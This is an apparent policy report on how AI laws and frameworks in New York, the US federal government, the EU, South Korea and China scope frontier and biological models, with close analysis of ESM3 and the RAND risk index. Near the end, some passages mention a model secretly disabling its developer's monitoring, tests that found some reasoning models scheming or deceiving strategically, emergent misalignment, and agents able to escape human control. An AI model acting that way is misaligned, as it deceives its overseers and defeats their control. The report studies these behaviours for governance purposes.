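An early New York State Senate text of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million, as in SB 1047. It also included any model produced by applying knowledge distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, to a frontier model. Distillation is among the loopholes that Pistillo and Villalobos describe, and the New York text closed it by classifying these models by origin instead of size. A small model distilled from a large one would have been in scope even if it had cost very little to train. In such a case, origin is a better guide to capability than compute, but it isn't a hazardous property, because a distilled model might have lost most of the original model's dangerous skills.

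New York then amended the act. The amendments appear to have brought it close to California's law and replaced the cost of compute with developer revenue above $500 million. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026).

Illinois has also passed a law, SB 315. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, counts three states that now have statutes governing the most capable general-purpose models.

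### Federal rules in 2026

No binding federal rule of 2026 appears to set a scope of this kind. The nearest equivalent is voluntary and is again based on dangerous skills. *Executive Order 14409*, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, directs agencies to develop a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency designates these models after consulting other officials.

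As written, the order sets a threshold based only on a hazardous property. It doesn't mention compute, parameters or revenue, and it keeps only cyberattacks from the three risks that Biden's order named. Although the order uses the word "frontier", a specialised hacking model of modest general ability could in principle meet the threshold.

The vetting may be narrower in practice. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* cites a Politico report, based on people familiar with the matter, that it would focus only on top-tier products from US developers and exempt lower-cost software. If that is accurate, officials would apply a combined criterion, measuring a model's cyber skills only if it is among the leading models. A cheap model that was unusually good at breaking into computers would not be vetted, and AND rules have this weakness for dangerous skills in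 general.

Little else about the threshold is public. According to the Congressional Research Service, the order did not define a covered frontier model and left that to agencies, with a deadline of 1 August. In CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, an official confirmed that the framework was complete but gave no details. As of 10 September, the White House had still not released it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

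Secrecy may help measurement, because developers can't train a model on test questions they have never seen. OpenAI found this kind of contamination, among other faults, in SWE-bench Verified. But outsiders can't judge whether a secret threshold is too high, and a developer has to ask the government whether its model is covered. These drawbacks are tolerable while the consequences are voluntary. A developer that takes part gives the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and the order rules out using this process to create a mandatory licence. The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part or if the criteria are too narrow. It also notes that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities, so the government does not rely only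 on the voluntary framework to respond to dangerous skills.

Bills in Congress lean towards California's approach. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) describes a House bill that would define a frontier model by the same 10^26 threshold, counting later modifications. The bill's text, *The FRONTIER Act*, repeats California's three elements of a foundation model: broad data, general output and adaptability to many tasks. Its heavier tiers depend on how much a developer and its affiliates have spent on AI development over the past 36 months. Spending tracks frontier work more closely than revenue does. A new company that has raised billions of dollars and sold almost nothing would fall below California's revenue threshold but could be in one of the bill's heavier tiers.

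If Congress adopted such a definition, it would also affect California, because SB 53 requires the Department of Technology to align its recommendations with any definition in federal law, as far as that is consistent with the act's purposes.

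## Biological models: a lower compute line and an index of misuse

Almost every biological model falls below the 10^26 FLOP threshold in California's law and the House bill. These models may handle only proteins or DNA, and developers can train them for a small fraction of the cost of a leading chatbot. Some could still help a hostile user design a more dangerous pathogen, which makes biology a hard case for any rule that starts from general capability. The clearest example of a lowered compute threshold is the one for biological models in Biden's 2023 order. There is also an index that grades specialised biological tools by their potential for misuse.

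### Narrow, cheap and still hazardous

Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, separates the risks of large language models from those of biological design tools. A language model may lower the barriers to an attack by explaining the science to non-experts and helping with laboratory work. A design tool proposes new biological sequences or structures, and could raise the ceiling of harm by enabling pathogens worse than any seen so far. General capability is a reasonable guide to how far a language model lowers the barriers, because the same broad knowledge is useful to students and attackers. It is a poor guide to what a design tool can do, because a tool that is good at biological design may be unable to answer a simple question in English. Halstead, in *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, argues that these tools may pose greater risks than language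 models and will probably need their own policy.

Compute is also a poor guide to risk. Zakaria (2026), in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, a presentation for the research institute RAND Europe, notes that developers can build many design tools with modest computing resources and open data, so export controls on advanced chips often have no effect on them. The largest protein model identified in Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives*, xTrimoPGLM-100B, took roughly as much compute as GPT-3, a language model from three years earlier. Meta and Google DeepMind regularly use ten or a hundred times more compute on models for other purposes than on their protein models. Most of the biological models in Epoch AI's dataset are also free to download, and a developer cannot recall a model once other people have copies.

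Chatbots and design tools may become more dangerous in combination. Sandbrink expected their convergence to increase the maximum possible harm and enable more people to cause it. Zakaria argues that the risk changes fundamentally when a general-purpose model does the planning and uses a design tool, and the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) is devoted to such pairings. It is unclear how a rule that classifies one model at a time would cover them. The chatbot may pass its tests because it can't design proteins, and the design tool may fall below every compute threshold.

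### A compute line a thousand times lower

In Biden's order, the interim reporting line fell from 10^26 operations to 10^23 for a model trained "using primarily biological sequence data".

This is the simplest form of a lowered compute line, with the type of training data as the hazardous property. A company that used 10^24 operations to train a model on English text did not have to report it, but would have had to if it had used the same compute on protein sequences.

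Data type has a great advantage over the other hazardous properties in this field because a developer knows it before training starts, without running a test. However, it is a loose sign of danger. According to Epoch AI, 97% of the entries in UniProtKB, a large protein database, come from cellular organisms such as animals, plants and bacteria, and only 2% come from viruses. Some of those organisms and viruses cause disease, but most of the data has nothing to do with weapons. A model for improving the enzymes in washing powder had the hazardous property just as fully as a model of viruses. A false alarm did little harm, because the only consequence was a duty to report.

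The more serious problem was that the rule applied to almost no models in its first months. Epoch AI found one model above the line, xTrimoPGLM-100B, at about 6 × 10^23 operations. Researchers at Tsinghua University and the Chinese company BioMap had trained it, so it is doubtful that an American reporting duty would have covered it. More than a dozen other models were within a factor of ten of the line. The compute used to train biological models had been growing by a factor of eight to ten each year, which suggests that their successors would soon have crossed it.

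Epoch AI also identified a gap in the lower line, which covers only models trained "primarily" on biological data. Galactica-120B, a language model, was trained with more than 10^23 operations on data that included biological databases. Since biology was a minority of that data, the lower line probably did not apply. A much larger model could train on every known protein sequence and still not be "primarily" biological. A model trained with 10^25 operations typically learns from about ten trillion tokens, and Epoch AI puts the stock of known protein sequences at around seven billion. At roughly 245 tokens per sequence, the ratio in one large protein dataset, the entire stock would come to about 1.7 trillion tokens, or 17% of that model's training data.

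A better rule would count the compute that a developer uses to train on biological data, whatever else the model learns. In this example, that compute would be about 17% of 10^25, or 1.7 × 10^24 operations, which is 17 times the lower line. Developers would have to record how much of each type of data they use, but they already need most of that information to plan a training run.

### After the revocation

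Nothing equivalent appears to have replaced the biological line after President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* (Manlangit, Hau Sorensen and colleagues, 2026) gives the most direct account. It reviews 14 American and four British laws, policies and guidance documents that might apply to protein-design models, and finds none with an enforceable trigger that applies to a model's output before someone makes physical material from it. The paper was written at a hackathon and lawyers did not check its reading of each rule, so it deserves some caution.

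The closest federal rules apply at a later stage. Guidance on screening synthetic DNA orders, for instance, applies when a customer orders genetic material, not when a model designs it. Another Trump order, number 14292, told agencies to revise or replace the 2024 policies on risky biological research and DNA screening, but it too lacks a trigger specific to AI. Manlangit and colleagues therefore describe the system as materially weakened, not completely removed.

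California's SB 53 sets no lower compute line for biological models. It covers only models trained on broad data and designed for general output, so it would exclude a pure protein model of any size. The federal order of June 2026 covers only cyber skills.

### ESM3 and the question of its size

ESM3, a protein model that EvolutionaryScale announced in June 2024, shows how much the choice of compute line matters. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. A user supplies what is known about a protein's sequence, structure and function, and ESM3 fills in the rest. In *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model*, Hayes, Rao and colleagues (2024) used it to design a green fluorescent protein that shares only 58% of its sequence with the nearest known fluorescent protein. Natural proteins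 that different have evolved separately for more than 500 million years.

Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026), in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, ask whether the EU AI Act covers ESM3. They mistakenly report that training the smallest version, which has 1.4 billion parameters, took 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP. Hayes and colleagues give that figure for the largest version, which has 98 billion parameters, and EvolutionaryScale's *ESM3* also gives a total of just over 10^24 FLOP for that version.

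This can be confirmed with the rule of thumb that training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens processed. For the largest version, 6 × 98.5 billion × 1.8 trillion gives 1.06 × 10^24 operations. A model with 1.4 billion parameters would need to process about 127 trillion tokens to reach the same total, but Hayes and colleagues used at most about 320 billion.

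| Version of ESM3 | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | Above 10^23? | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1.4 billion | 6.7 × 10^20 or 2.7 × 10^21, depending on the run | No | An open version is free to download |
| Medium | 7.7 billion | 2.5 × 10^22 | No | Through the company's interface |
| Large | 98.5 billion | 1.07 × 10^24 | Yes | Through the company's interface |

The error matters because Qureshi and colleagues are mainly concerned with the small version, which anyone can copy and run. They write that even this version exceeds the EU's 10^23 marker for general-purpose models by an order of magnitude, but it falls short of the marker by a factor of at least 37.

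By the corrected figures, only the large version of ESM3 was above the American line of 10^23, and it was released while Biden's order was still in force. EvolutionaryScale offers that version through an interface with safety filters. The downloadable version, over which the company has least control, fell far below the line. So even a compute threshold a thousand times lower than the general one would have covered only the version with safeguards.

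That doesn't make the small version more dangerous than the larger ones. Hayes and colleagues found that larger versions solve harder design problems. According to EvolutionaryScale's *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1*, the company also removed virus data from the open version's training set, along with some proteins from organisms on an official US list of dangerous agents. A rule based on data type and compute would ignore this precaution. To reward it, a regulator would need a narrower property, such as training on data from dangerous pathogens, and a way to check that the developer had left the data out.

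### The language test in the EU guidelines

The large version of ESM3 was trained with 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the 10^25 FLOP threshold above which the EU presumes systemic risk. It could still enter the systemic-risk class by another route, but only if it first counts as a general-purpose model.

The Act leaves open whether ESM3 is a general-purpose AI model. Qureshi and colleagues consider it clear that developers can build ESM3 into many other systems, which is one element of the definition. It is less clear whether a model has "significant generality" when all its tasks lie within one field. Recital 98 supports including ESM3, because it attributes generality to models with at least a billion parameters that learn from large amounts of data by self-supervision. All three versions of ESM3 meet that description. Recital 99 supports the opposite reading, because its examples involve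 text, audio, images and video. Specialists in biological models don't treat ESM3 as narrow. When Manlangit and colleagues compiled a list of protein-engineering models from an Epoch AI dataset, ESM3 was missing because the dataset classified it as "General purpose".

The Commission's 2025 guidelines mostly settle the question. As Qureshi and colleagues quote them, the indicative test for a general-purpose model is that its training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP and that it can generate language, or produce images or video from text. The Commission explains that a model can use language to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and that no other type of output brings such a wide range of capabilities. Its examples of models outside the definition include those that play chess or simulate weather and physical systems.

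ESM3 is probably outside the class because it generates proteins and takes very limited language input. Qureshi and colleagues go slightly too far when they write that it receives no human language at any stage, since users can prompt it with keywords for a protein's function. But those keywords come from a fixed vocabulary of biological labels, which falls far short of the ability to communicate and reason that the Commission has in mind. The classification remains uncertain because the guidelines are not binding and call for a case-by-case assessment, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

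Annex XIII names biological sequences as an example of the inputs and outputs that the Commission should weigh when it designates a model. Qureshi and colleagues read this as a sign that lawmakers had biological risks in mind. They may well be right, but the criterion does not help with ESM3, because the Commission can apply the annex only to a model that already counts as general-purpose. The criterion could matter for a chatbot that also reads and writes protein sequences, but if a model does nothing else, the Commission never gets to consider its hazards under the annex.

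The American order and the EU guidelines both use a threshold of 10^23, but they treat biological models in opposite ways. The order covered models of that size because of their biological data, whereas the guidelines exclude models that produce biological data and no language.

### Four ways to bring such models in

Qureshi and colleagues propose four remedies, which the EU could combine:

- The Commission reads "generality" broadly, accepts ESM3 as a general-purpose model, and then designates it as having systemic risk.
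- The Commission revises its guidelines, either by dropping the language requirement, by making an exception to it, or by adding a test for generality within a specialised field.
- Lawmakers amend Article 51 so that the Commission can designate a model that meets the Annex XIII criteria even if it is not general-purpose.
- The EU uses other laws, for example by adding biological models to its list of dual-use exports or by including AI in its proposed Biotech Act.

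They consider designation the easiest short-term step and would prefer it combined with new guidelines. But designation faces a second obstacle besides generality, because the Act measures high-impact capabilities against the most advanced general-purpose models, and ESM3 is at the frontier only in protein design. The Commission would have to argue that leading one field is equivalent to matching the leading chatbots across many fields, or that ESM3 has an equivalent impact. Either argument would be easy to challenge in court.

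New guidelines would avoid a dispute over a single model, and the Commission could issue them alone. But simply dropping the language requirement would leave 10^23 FLOP as the remaining test. By the corrected compute figures, the large version of ESM3 would meet it, while the open version would still fall short. Weather models above 10^23 FLOP would also qualify, although nobody has suggested including them. A test for generality within a field would work better with a lower compute line for biology.

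Amending the Act would take the longest and have the broadest effect. It would separate the hazardous property from generality, so a narrow model could enter the class because of that property. The export list is more limited because, as Qureshi and colleagues acknowledge, border controls do nothing about misuse within the EU.

All four remedies come late for the open version of ESM3. The developer of a model in the class would typically have to restrict who can use it, but the company can no longer do that for copies already on other people's computers. A new rule would mainly affect later models.

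### Do the tools raise the risk at all?

Not everyone accepts that biological tools need such rules. Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, knew of no case in which someone had used such a tool to cause real-world harm. They object to studies that assess what a tool can do in the abstract, because a digital design is only one part of an attack. They want research on the whole chain, including making and using a biological agent. They also ask for comparisons against a baseline, such as how much a tool adds to what an attacker could already do with existing software and the internet.

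Qureshi and colleagues reply with a model of the "biorisk chain", which divides an attack into seven steps from intention to release. They judge that ESM3 could make four of these steps easier. They also cite Sandberg and Nelson, who argue that easing several steps raises the attack's chance of success even if no single tool covers the whole chain.

A simplified calculation shows what the two sides disagree about. If each of the seven steps has an independent 50% chance of success, an attack succeeds 0.8% of the time. A tool that raises the chance at four steps to 70% raises the total to 3%, almost four times as high. If one of the other three steps, such as getting materials without detection, has only a 1% chance, the tool still multiplies the risk by almost four, but only from 0.016% to 0.06%. Peppin and colleagues ask for evidence about those remaining steps, which the chain model can't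 provide. Qureshi and colleagues concede that their ratings are subjective, that they drew them from ESM3's documentation, and that the model combines serious practical barriers into a single step.

Some of the evidence against Peppin and colleagues concerns systems that guide users, as chatbots do, rather than protein models. Qureshi and colleagues cite *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, in which Brent and McKelvey (2025) conclude that models can already guide motivated users towards biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues report that AI systems can apparently give substantially more help with weapons development than the internet alone, but that larger studies need to confirm this. Neither finding shows how much a protein model would help someone who already has the expertise to use it.

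The lack of known harm is also weak evidence of safety, since attacks of this kind are rare and the most capable tools are new. In Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), Steph Guerra of RAND said in August that capabilities were advancing very fast but that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed". She was more worried about open-source tools and data than about drug companies' proprietary ones. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, described progress in biological tools in spring 2026 as steady and incremental.

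This is enough to justify a duty to test and report, which would produce some of the evidence that Peppin and colleagues say is missing, but it is a weak basis for withholding tools from the scientists who use them to work on vaccines and medicines.

### The Global Risk Index

RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, tried to identify which biological tools deserve attention. Their Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools (2025) examines each tool individually instead of inferring danger from compute or data type.

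The team first defined eight categories of tool, including protein engineering, genome design, prediction of pathogen properties, vaccine design, and the planning and automation of experiments. It then searched for tools in each category. According to Zakaria, it found 1,131: 890 from the scientific literature, 196 from experts and 45 from a targeted search. Of these, 367 looked as if they might be at the frontier of their field. The team reduced them to a "minimal set" of 57, chosen to cover a variety of tasks, designs and capabilities relevant to misuse.

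The assessors scored the 57 tools on capability relevant to misuse and on maturity and availability, meaning how finished a tool is and how easily someone can get it. A composite of the scores placed each tool at one of three action levels. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* gives the number of tools in each of the upper two levels, and the number in the lowest is 57 minus those two counts.

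| Action level | Tools | Share of the 57 |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended action ("Red") | 13 | 23% |
| Consider action ("Amber") | 15 | 26% |
| No immediate action required | 29 | 51% |

Bengio and colleagues add that 61.5% of the tools in the top level (eight of 13) are fully open source. Another study they cite found any safeguards in only 3% of 375 biological tools.

The index combines a dangerous skill with availability, which is closer to an affordance. It does not measure how a tool performs outside biology, so it does not use a combined criterion. Selecting tools near the frontier of their own category is a narrow capability screen, and it could have excluded an older tool with a dangerous function before it was scored.

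The results depend heavily on how the two scores are combined, and neither Zakaria nor RAND gives the formula. If assessors mark both from 1 to 5, a very dangerous tool that its developer tightly controls might get 5 for danger and 1 for availability, while a moderately dangerous, moderately available tool gets 3 for each. Adding the scores gives both tools 6, while multiplying them gives the controlled tool 5 and the other 9. A sum lets extreme danger offset tight control, whereas a product is closer to an AND rule, in which a tool must be both dangerous and obtainable. The published counts show only that a tool could reach the top level without being fully open, as five of the 13 tools there did.

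The 23% also does not show what share of all biological tools is dangerous, because the team picked the 57 for variety and for their position at the frontier. The figure will soon be out of date too, since most of the 57 had appeared within the 18 months before the research.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) proposes a similar scheme with a third factor. Its tiers depend on a tool's capabilities relevant to misuse, its accessibility, and the possible consequences of the biological function involved. The tiers are meant as a rough guide, not a validated scoring system, and a tool's tier can change with context. This flexibility is realistic because a vaccine laboratory and an attacker can use the same tool. It also makes the tiers hard to turn into law, since a developer could not determine a tool's tier from facts about the tool alone.

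The Global Risk Index would be hard to use as a legal rule for a different reason, which is that it does not name the tools it graded. Manlangit and colleagues believe the omission is deliberate, and it is sensible, because a public ranking would help attackers find the riskiest tools. But a developer can't contest a grade it doesn't know. For example, we can only guess what grades the index would give the larger version of ESM3, which is more capable, and the smaller version, which is easier to get.

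RAND's planned successor, the Risk Index Observatory, partly addresses this. It will monitor new tools continuously, with a language model doing some of the initial sorting before experts review the results. The public will see summaries, and trusted governments will see the detailed assessments. Developers will be able to enter a tool's characteristics and release plans into a calculator that estimates the risk and suggests safeguards. RAND stresses that the result will not be a safety certificate.

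## South Korea and China: capability joined to scale, setting and severity

The Global Risk Index grades a biological tool partly by how easily people can get it, which depends as much on the tool's surroundings as on the tool itself. South Korea and China also look beyond the model. South Korea's safety duties apply to an AI system only if it was trained with a great deal of compute, uses the most advanced technology and could seriously affect many people. A Chinese standards body grades risks by how intelligent a system is, where people use it and on what scale. A separate Chinese framework for developers considers the setting, the source of the threat and the dangerous capability involved. In all three South Korean and Chinese approaches, "hazardous" refers more to severity and setting than to a model's own tendencies.

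### Three conditions in South Korean law

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, together with an enforcement decree that fills in its details. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* divides the law into three tracks: transparency for generative and high-impact AI, safety requirements for frontier models, and wider duties for high-impact systems in sensitive fields. The safety track, in Article 32, comes closest to a combined criterion.

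A company under Article 32 must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the AI's life cycle, set up a system for managing safety incidents, and submit the results to the Minister of Science and ICT. BSA (2026), a software industry group, lists three conditions for these duties:

- The cumulative compute used in training is at least 10^26 FLOP, the same number as in California's law.
- The company built the AI, and operates it, with the most advanced AI technology.
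- The AI poses a risk of widespread and significant impact on human life, physical safety and fundamental rights.

An AI almost certainly has to meet all three conditions. BSA writes that it must, and Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026), a Korean law firm's summary of the final decree, joins the conditions with "and", citing Article 24 of the decree. According to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*, the government amended the decree on 20 July 2026. BSA described the three conditions a month later, so the amendment seems to have left them in place.

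Other accounts are less clear. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) gives compute as the only trigger, and Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* describes the drafts as covering systems above 10^26 or those "otherwise designated". BSA contradicts its own list a page later by saying that any AI above the compute threshold is in scope. The Act's wording may explain the confusion. In September 2025, before the decree was final, ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025) described Article 32 as a compute trigger and called for lawmakers to amend it. The other two conditions therefore appear to come from the decree, and a summary based on the Act can easily miss them.

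### Who decides, and whether any model qualifies

Under the September 2025 draft, a system had to reach 10^26 FLOP and also meet criteria that the minister would publish, according to Chambers' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act*. The final decree states the non-numerical conditions itself, but neither Shin & Kim nor BSA mentions a benchmark for "most advanced" or a number of people for "widespread".

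In practice, the company probably has to make the first judgement. The ministry, which receives the results and enforces the law, can then disagree. A company can ask the minister to confirm whether its system counts as high-impact AI, but Shin & Kim describe no such procedure for the largest models.

A fixed compute threshold covers more and more ordinary models over time. South Korea's technology condition corrects this fault, because a model that no longer uses the most advanced technology should drop out of the class. However, a model can then leave the class even though its risks haven't changed, a drawback that Hacker and colleagues also found in the EU's definition.

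The third condition is the hazard part of the rule and concerns the size of the possible harm. A model's skill with pathogens or tendency to deceive people could be evidence of such a risk, but the condition requires neither. A company would find it hard to deny that a leading chatbot with millions of users could have a widespread and significant impact. The condition may therefore exclude few models that meet the other two, except very large specialised ones, such as a model that only generates scenery for video games.

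At the start of the year, the government believed that no model qualified, either in South Korea or abroad, according to Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*. Asia Business Daily reported at the draft stage that no model had yet met the compute condition, although the government expected some to.

That view now looks out of date on compute. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) uses California's 10^26 line to identify which places host a frontier developer, based on outside estimates of training compute up to 30 July 2026. It treats the United States and China as the hosts, which implies that at least one developer there has crossed the line. A model above the line would still have to meet the other two conditions, and the ministry does not appear to have named any that does.

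The question has had little practical effect so far. *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* (Yoo, 2025) reports that the ministry rejected calls to suspend the duties but promised flexible enforcement. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* describes a grace period of at least a year, during which the ministry will generally defer investigations and fines except in cases of serious social harm, such as loss of life or human rights violations.

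### How a modified model enters the class

In August 2026 the ministry was consulting on a draft notice on how companies would carry out their Article 32 duties. Under the draft, companies would count any computation related to training, including fine-tuning and data preparation, but could leave out computation that made no "substantial contribution" to improving the AI's capabilities. This exclusion would make the total a better indicator of capability, since a failed experiment adds operations without improving the model. But the draft doesn't define "substantial contribution", so two companies could report different totals for the same work.

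The notice would also cover a company that brings someone else's AI into scope through a "substantial modification". Suppose a developer trains a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and a customer uses another 2 × 10^25 to fine-tune it. The total of 1.1 × 10^26 meets the compute condition. If the other conditions are also met, the customer takes on all of the Article 32 duties, while the original developer has none because its own model is below the compute threshold. BSA objects that the customer would have to assess risks from a training stage it took no part in, without the original training data or test results. California's law probably avoids this result.

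The draft notice defines risk as the likelihood that someone's life, body or fundamental rights will be infringed, together with the severity of the harm. An "AI-related safety incident" occurs when a malfunction or similar cause leads to such an infringement or to serious harm to public safety. The company must report the incident within 24 hours of learning of it. If a model secretly disabled its developer's monitoring but hurt nobody, that would probably not count as an incident, although California's SB 53 could require a report.

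These rules may change before anyone enforces them. In March 2026 the ministry set up a working group to review the Act. BSA expects the group to consider whether compute is still an appropriate criterion and whether the duties should apply to models or to the systems built on them. It wants the ministry to postpone the notice until the group has finished.

### The class for high-impact uses

High-impact AI is a separate class, based on how a system is used. Shin & Kim describe it as AI that may significantly affect, or pose risks to, human life, physical safety or fundamental rights in specific areas, such as recruitment and loan screening. CSET's English translation of the Act, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, also lists student assessment in schools, and the government can add areas by decree. The decree's criteria include the area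 of use and the severity and frequency of the risks to fundamental rights.

Companies that provide high-impact AI must manage its risks, be able to explain it, protect its users, have people supervise it and keep records for five years. The Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* points out that one system can belong to both classes and face both sets of duties. The following hypothetical cases show how the two classes would probably apply.

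| System | Article 32 safety duties | High-impact duties |
|---|---|---|
| Leading chatbot, trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP and used by millions | Probably yes | Only where a company uses it in a listed area |
| Chatbot trained with the same compute, now well behind the leaders | Probably no | Only where a company uses it in a listed area |
| Loan-screening model trained with 10^20 FLOP | No | Probably yes |
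| Chatbot trained with 6 × 10^25 FLOP that gives expert help with pathogens | No | Not because of that skill |

The chatbot in the last case belongs to neither class. It doesn't meet the compute condition for the first, however dangerous its knowledge is, and the second depends on what companies use an AI for rather than what a criminal could do with it.

South Korea and the EU each have one class for the most advanced AI and another for sensitive uses, so they differ less than Asia News Network suggests when it contrasts South Korea's technical thresholds with an EU approach based on applications. The EU's compute threshold for the advanced class is a tenth of South Korea's, and a model that passes it is presumed to belong in that class, whereas South Korea adds two further conditions. If it is unclear whether a model could have a serious, widespread effect, the model stays in the EU's class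 but may fall outside South Korea's.

### China's five grades of risk

China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 makes the setting part of the grade itself. Jiang (2025), in *New AI safety governance framework unveiled*, reported its release on 15 September 2025 at a cybersecurity conference in Kunming. The national computer emergency response centre, CNCERT/CC, developed it with research institutes and companies. The first version, from 2024, had introduced only the idea of grading AI systems. According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, the new one also grades risks, using three factors:

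- the application scenario, or what people use the AI for;
- its level of intelligence;
- the scale of the application.

The result is one of five levels: low, moderate, considerable, major or extremely serious.

The scheme uses a combined criterion, since level of intelligence is a general capability, while scenario and scale describe where and how widely a system is used. SESEC describes the grading as a set of principles and gives no weights or formula, so it is unclear how the factors determine a grade.

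The grade would depend heavily on how the scores are combined. If an assessor scored each factor from 1 to 5, a very capable model that helps a few hundred people write poems might get 5 for intelligence, 1 for scenario and 1 for scale. Its risk would be extremely serious if the highest score determined the grade, as under an OR rule, low if the lowest score did, as under an AND rule, and moderate if the scores were averaged, at about 2.3. A much simpler model that controls traffic signals across a country might get 2, 5 and 5, for an average of 4, or major risk. Averaging would therefore rate the simpler model as riskier than the capable one, because two of the three factors concern how a model is used.

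This is sensible for preventing accidents in hospitals or power grids, but works less well for skills that are dangerous in any setting. If the poetry assistant also knew how to make a nerve agent, assessors could not tell from its official purpose or its few hundred users. The scheme also does not list propensities as a factor, so a tendency to deceive would affect the grade only if assessors counted it under one of the three listed factors.

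Grading by scenario also means one model can have many grades. A developer can't know all of them when it releases the model, because other companies choose the applications. The scheme is therefore better suited to supervising the companies that deploy AI than to deciding which models need testing before release.

The framework does not appear to be binding. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* calls it a technical document of a national standards committee and describes it as "exploring" ways to grade risk. A company could ignore its grade without breaking any rule, unless a law or regulator had adopted the scheme.

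The framework could still influence later rules. Sheehan and Singer (Carnegie Endowment, 2025) note that its contributors include China's most influential technical organisations close to government, as well as Alibaba and Huawei. They suggest that it may serve as a technical reference and a foundation for future policy. SESEC reports that the standards committee, TC260, is already preparing a national standard for classifying and grading AI applications. That standard could supply the missing method, though its title suggests that it will grade applications rather than models, as the framework does.

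### Yellow and red lines for developers

The *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* is a voluntary guide for developers of general-purpose models. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, published it in July 2025. It analyses each risk in three parts:

- The deployment environment is where and how the model runs, including its tools and the safeguards around it. This is close to affordance.
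- The threat source is whoever or whatever would cause the harm. It may be a criminal, or the model itself.
- The enabling capability is the skill that makes the harm possible.

Developers then compare the risk with two action thresholds, a yellow line that serves as an early warning and a red line that marks intolerable risk. Below the yellow line, in the green zone, a developer can release the model as usual and keep monitoring it. In the yellow zone, the model needs stronger safeguards and controlled deployment. In the red zone, the developer should suspend development, deployment or both.

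In a hypothetical biological example, the threat source is a person with some laboratory training who wants to grow a dangerous pathogen but keeps making mistakes. The enabling capability is finding errors in laboratory instructions, which a developer can test by planting mistakes in harmless protocols and comparing the model's corrections with those of human experts. In this example, the model does as well as the experts.

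The risk then depends on the deployment environment. If the model runs on the developer's servers, with filters and identity checks for biological questions, the attacker has to get past them. The developer might reasonably put this version in the yellow zone and limit its biological help to approved laboratories. If anyone can download the model, the attacker can avoid all of these controls, so the risk is higher even though the model's capability is the same. The downloadable version could justifiably be placed in the red zone if there is good evidence that it would let the attacker complete an attack that would otherwise fail.

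This combines a dangerous skill with a threat and a setting. The framework sets no threshold for general capability, so it does not use a combined criterion in the strict sense. It does rest on the "AI-45° Law", the principle that safety should improve in step with capability, like a 45-degree line on a graph of safety against capability.

Shanghai AI Laboratory applied the framework to recent models in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), which covered seven areas and found no model beyond a red line. No model crossed the yellow line for cyber offence or uncontrolled AI research, but most were in the yellow zone for persuasion and manipulation. For biological and chemical risks, the laboratory could not rule out that most models were in the yellow zone, and said that a firmer conclusion would need detailed threat modelling. Placing a model in a zone requires a judgement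 about who might attack and what would stand in the way, because skill tests measure only the enabling capability.

The framework gives a model's own tendencies more weight than the Korean conditions or the five Chinese grades do, because it treats the model as a possible threat source. In the 2025 tests for strategic deception and scheming, most models were in the green zone, but some reasoning models were in the yellow. Version 1.5 of the technical report (2026) kept deception among its five areas and added an experiment on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow task leads it to behave badly in unrelated ones.

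## Proposals that single out capable agents with long-term plans or high autonomy

Shanghai AI Laboratory tested models to judge whether they scheme. *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, *Science*, 2024) argues that no such test can be trusted for an agent capable enough to escape human control. It proposes classifying agents by how developers build them and forbidding the most capable ones that plan far ahead. Two proposals from 2025 share this concern but measure the hazard differently. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist, treats autonomy as one of three properties that place a system in a risk tier. Takayuki Osogami of IBM would limit how many steps an agent can take before a person has to step in.

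### What counts as a long-term planning agent

The *Science* article is about "long-term planning agents". It defines such an agent as an algorithm designed to produce plans and to prefer whichever plan it expects to serve a given goal better over a long time horizon. The host of a Center for AI Policy podcast read out this definition when he interviewed Cohen in September 2024.

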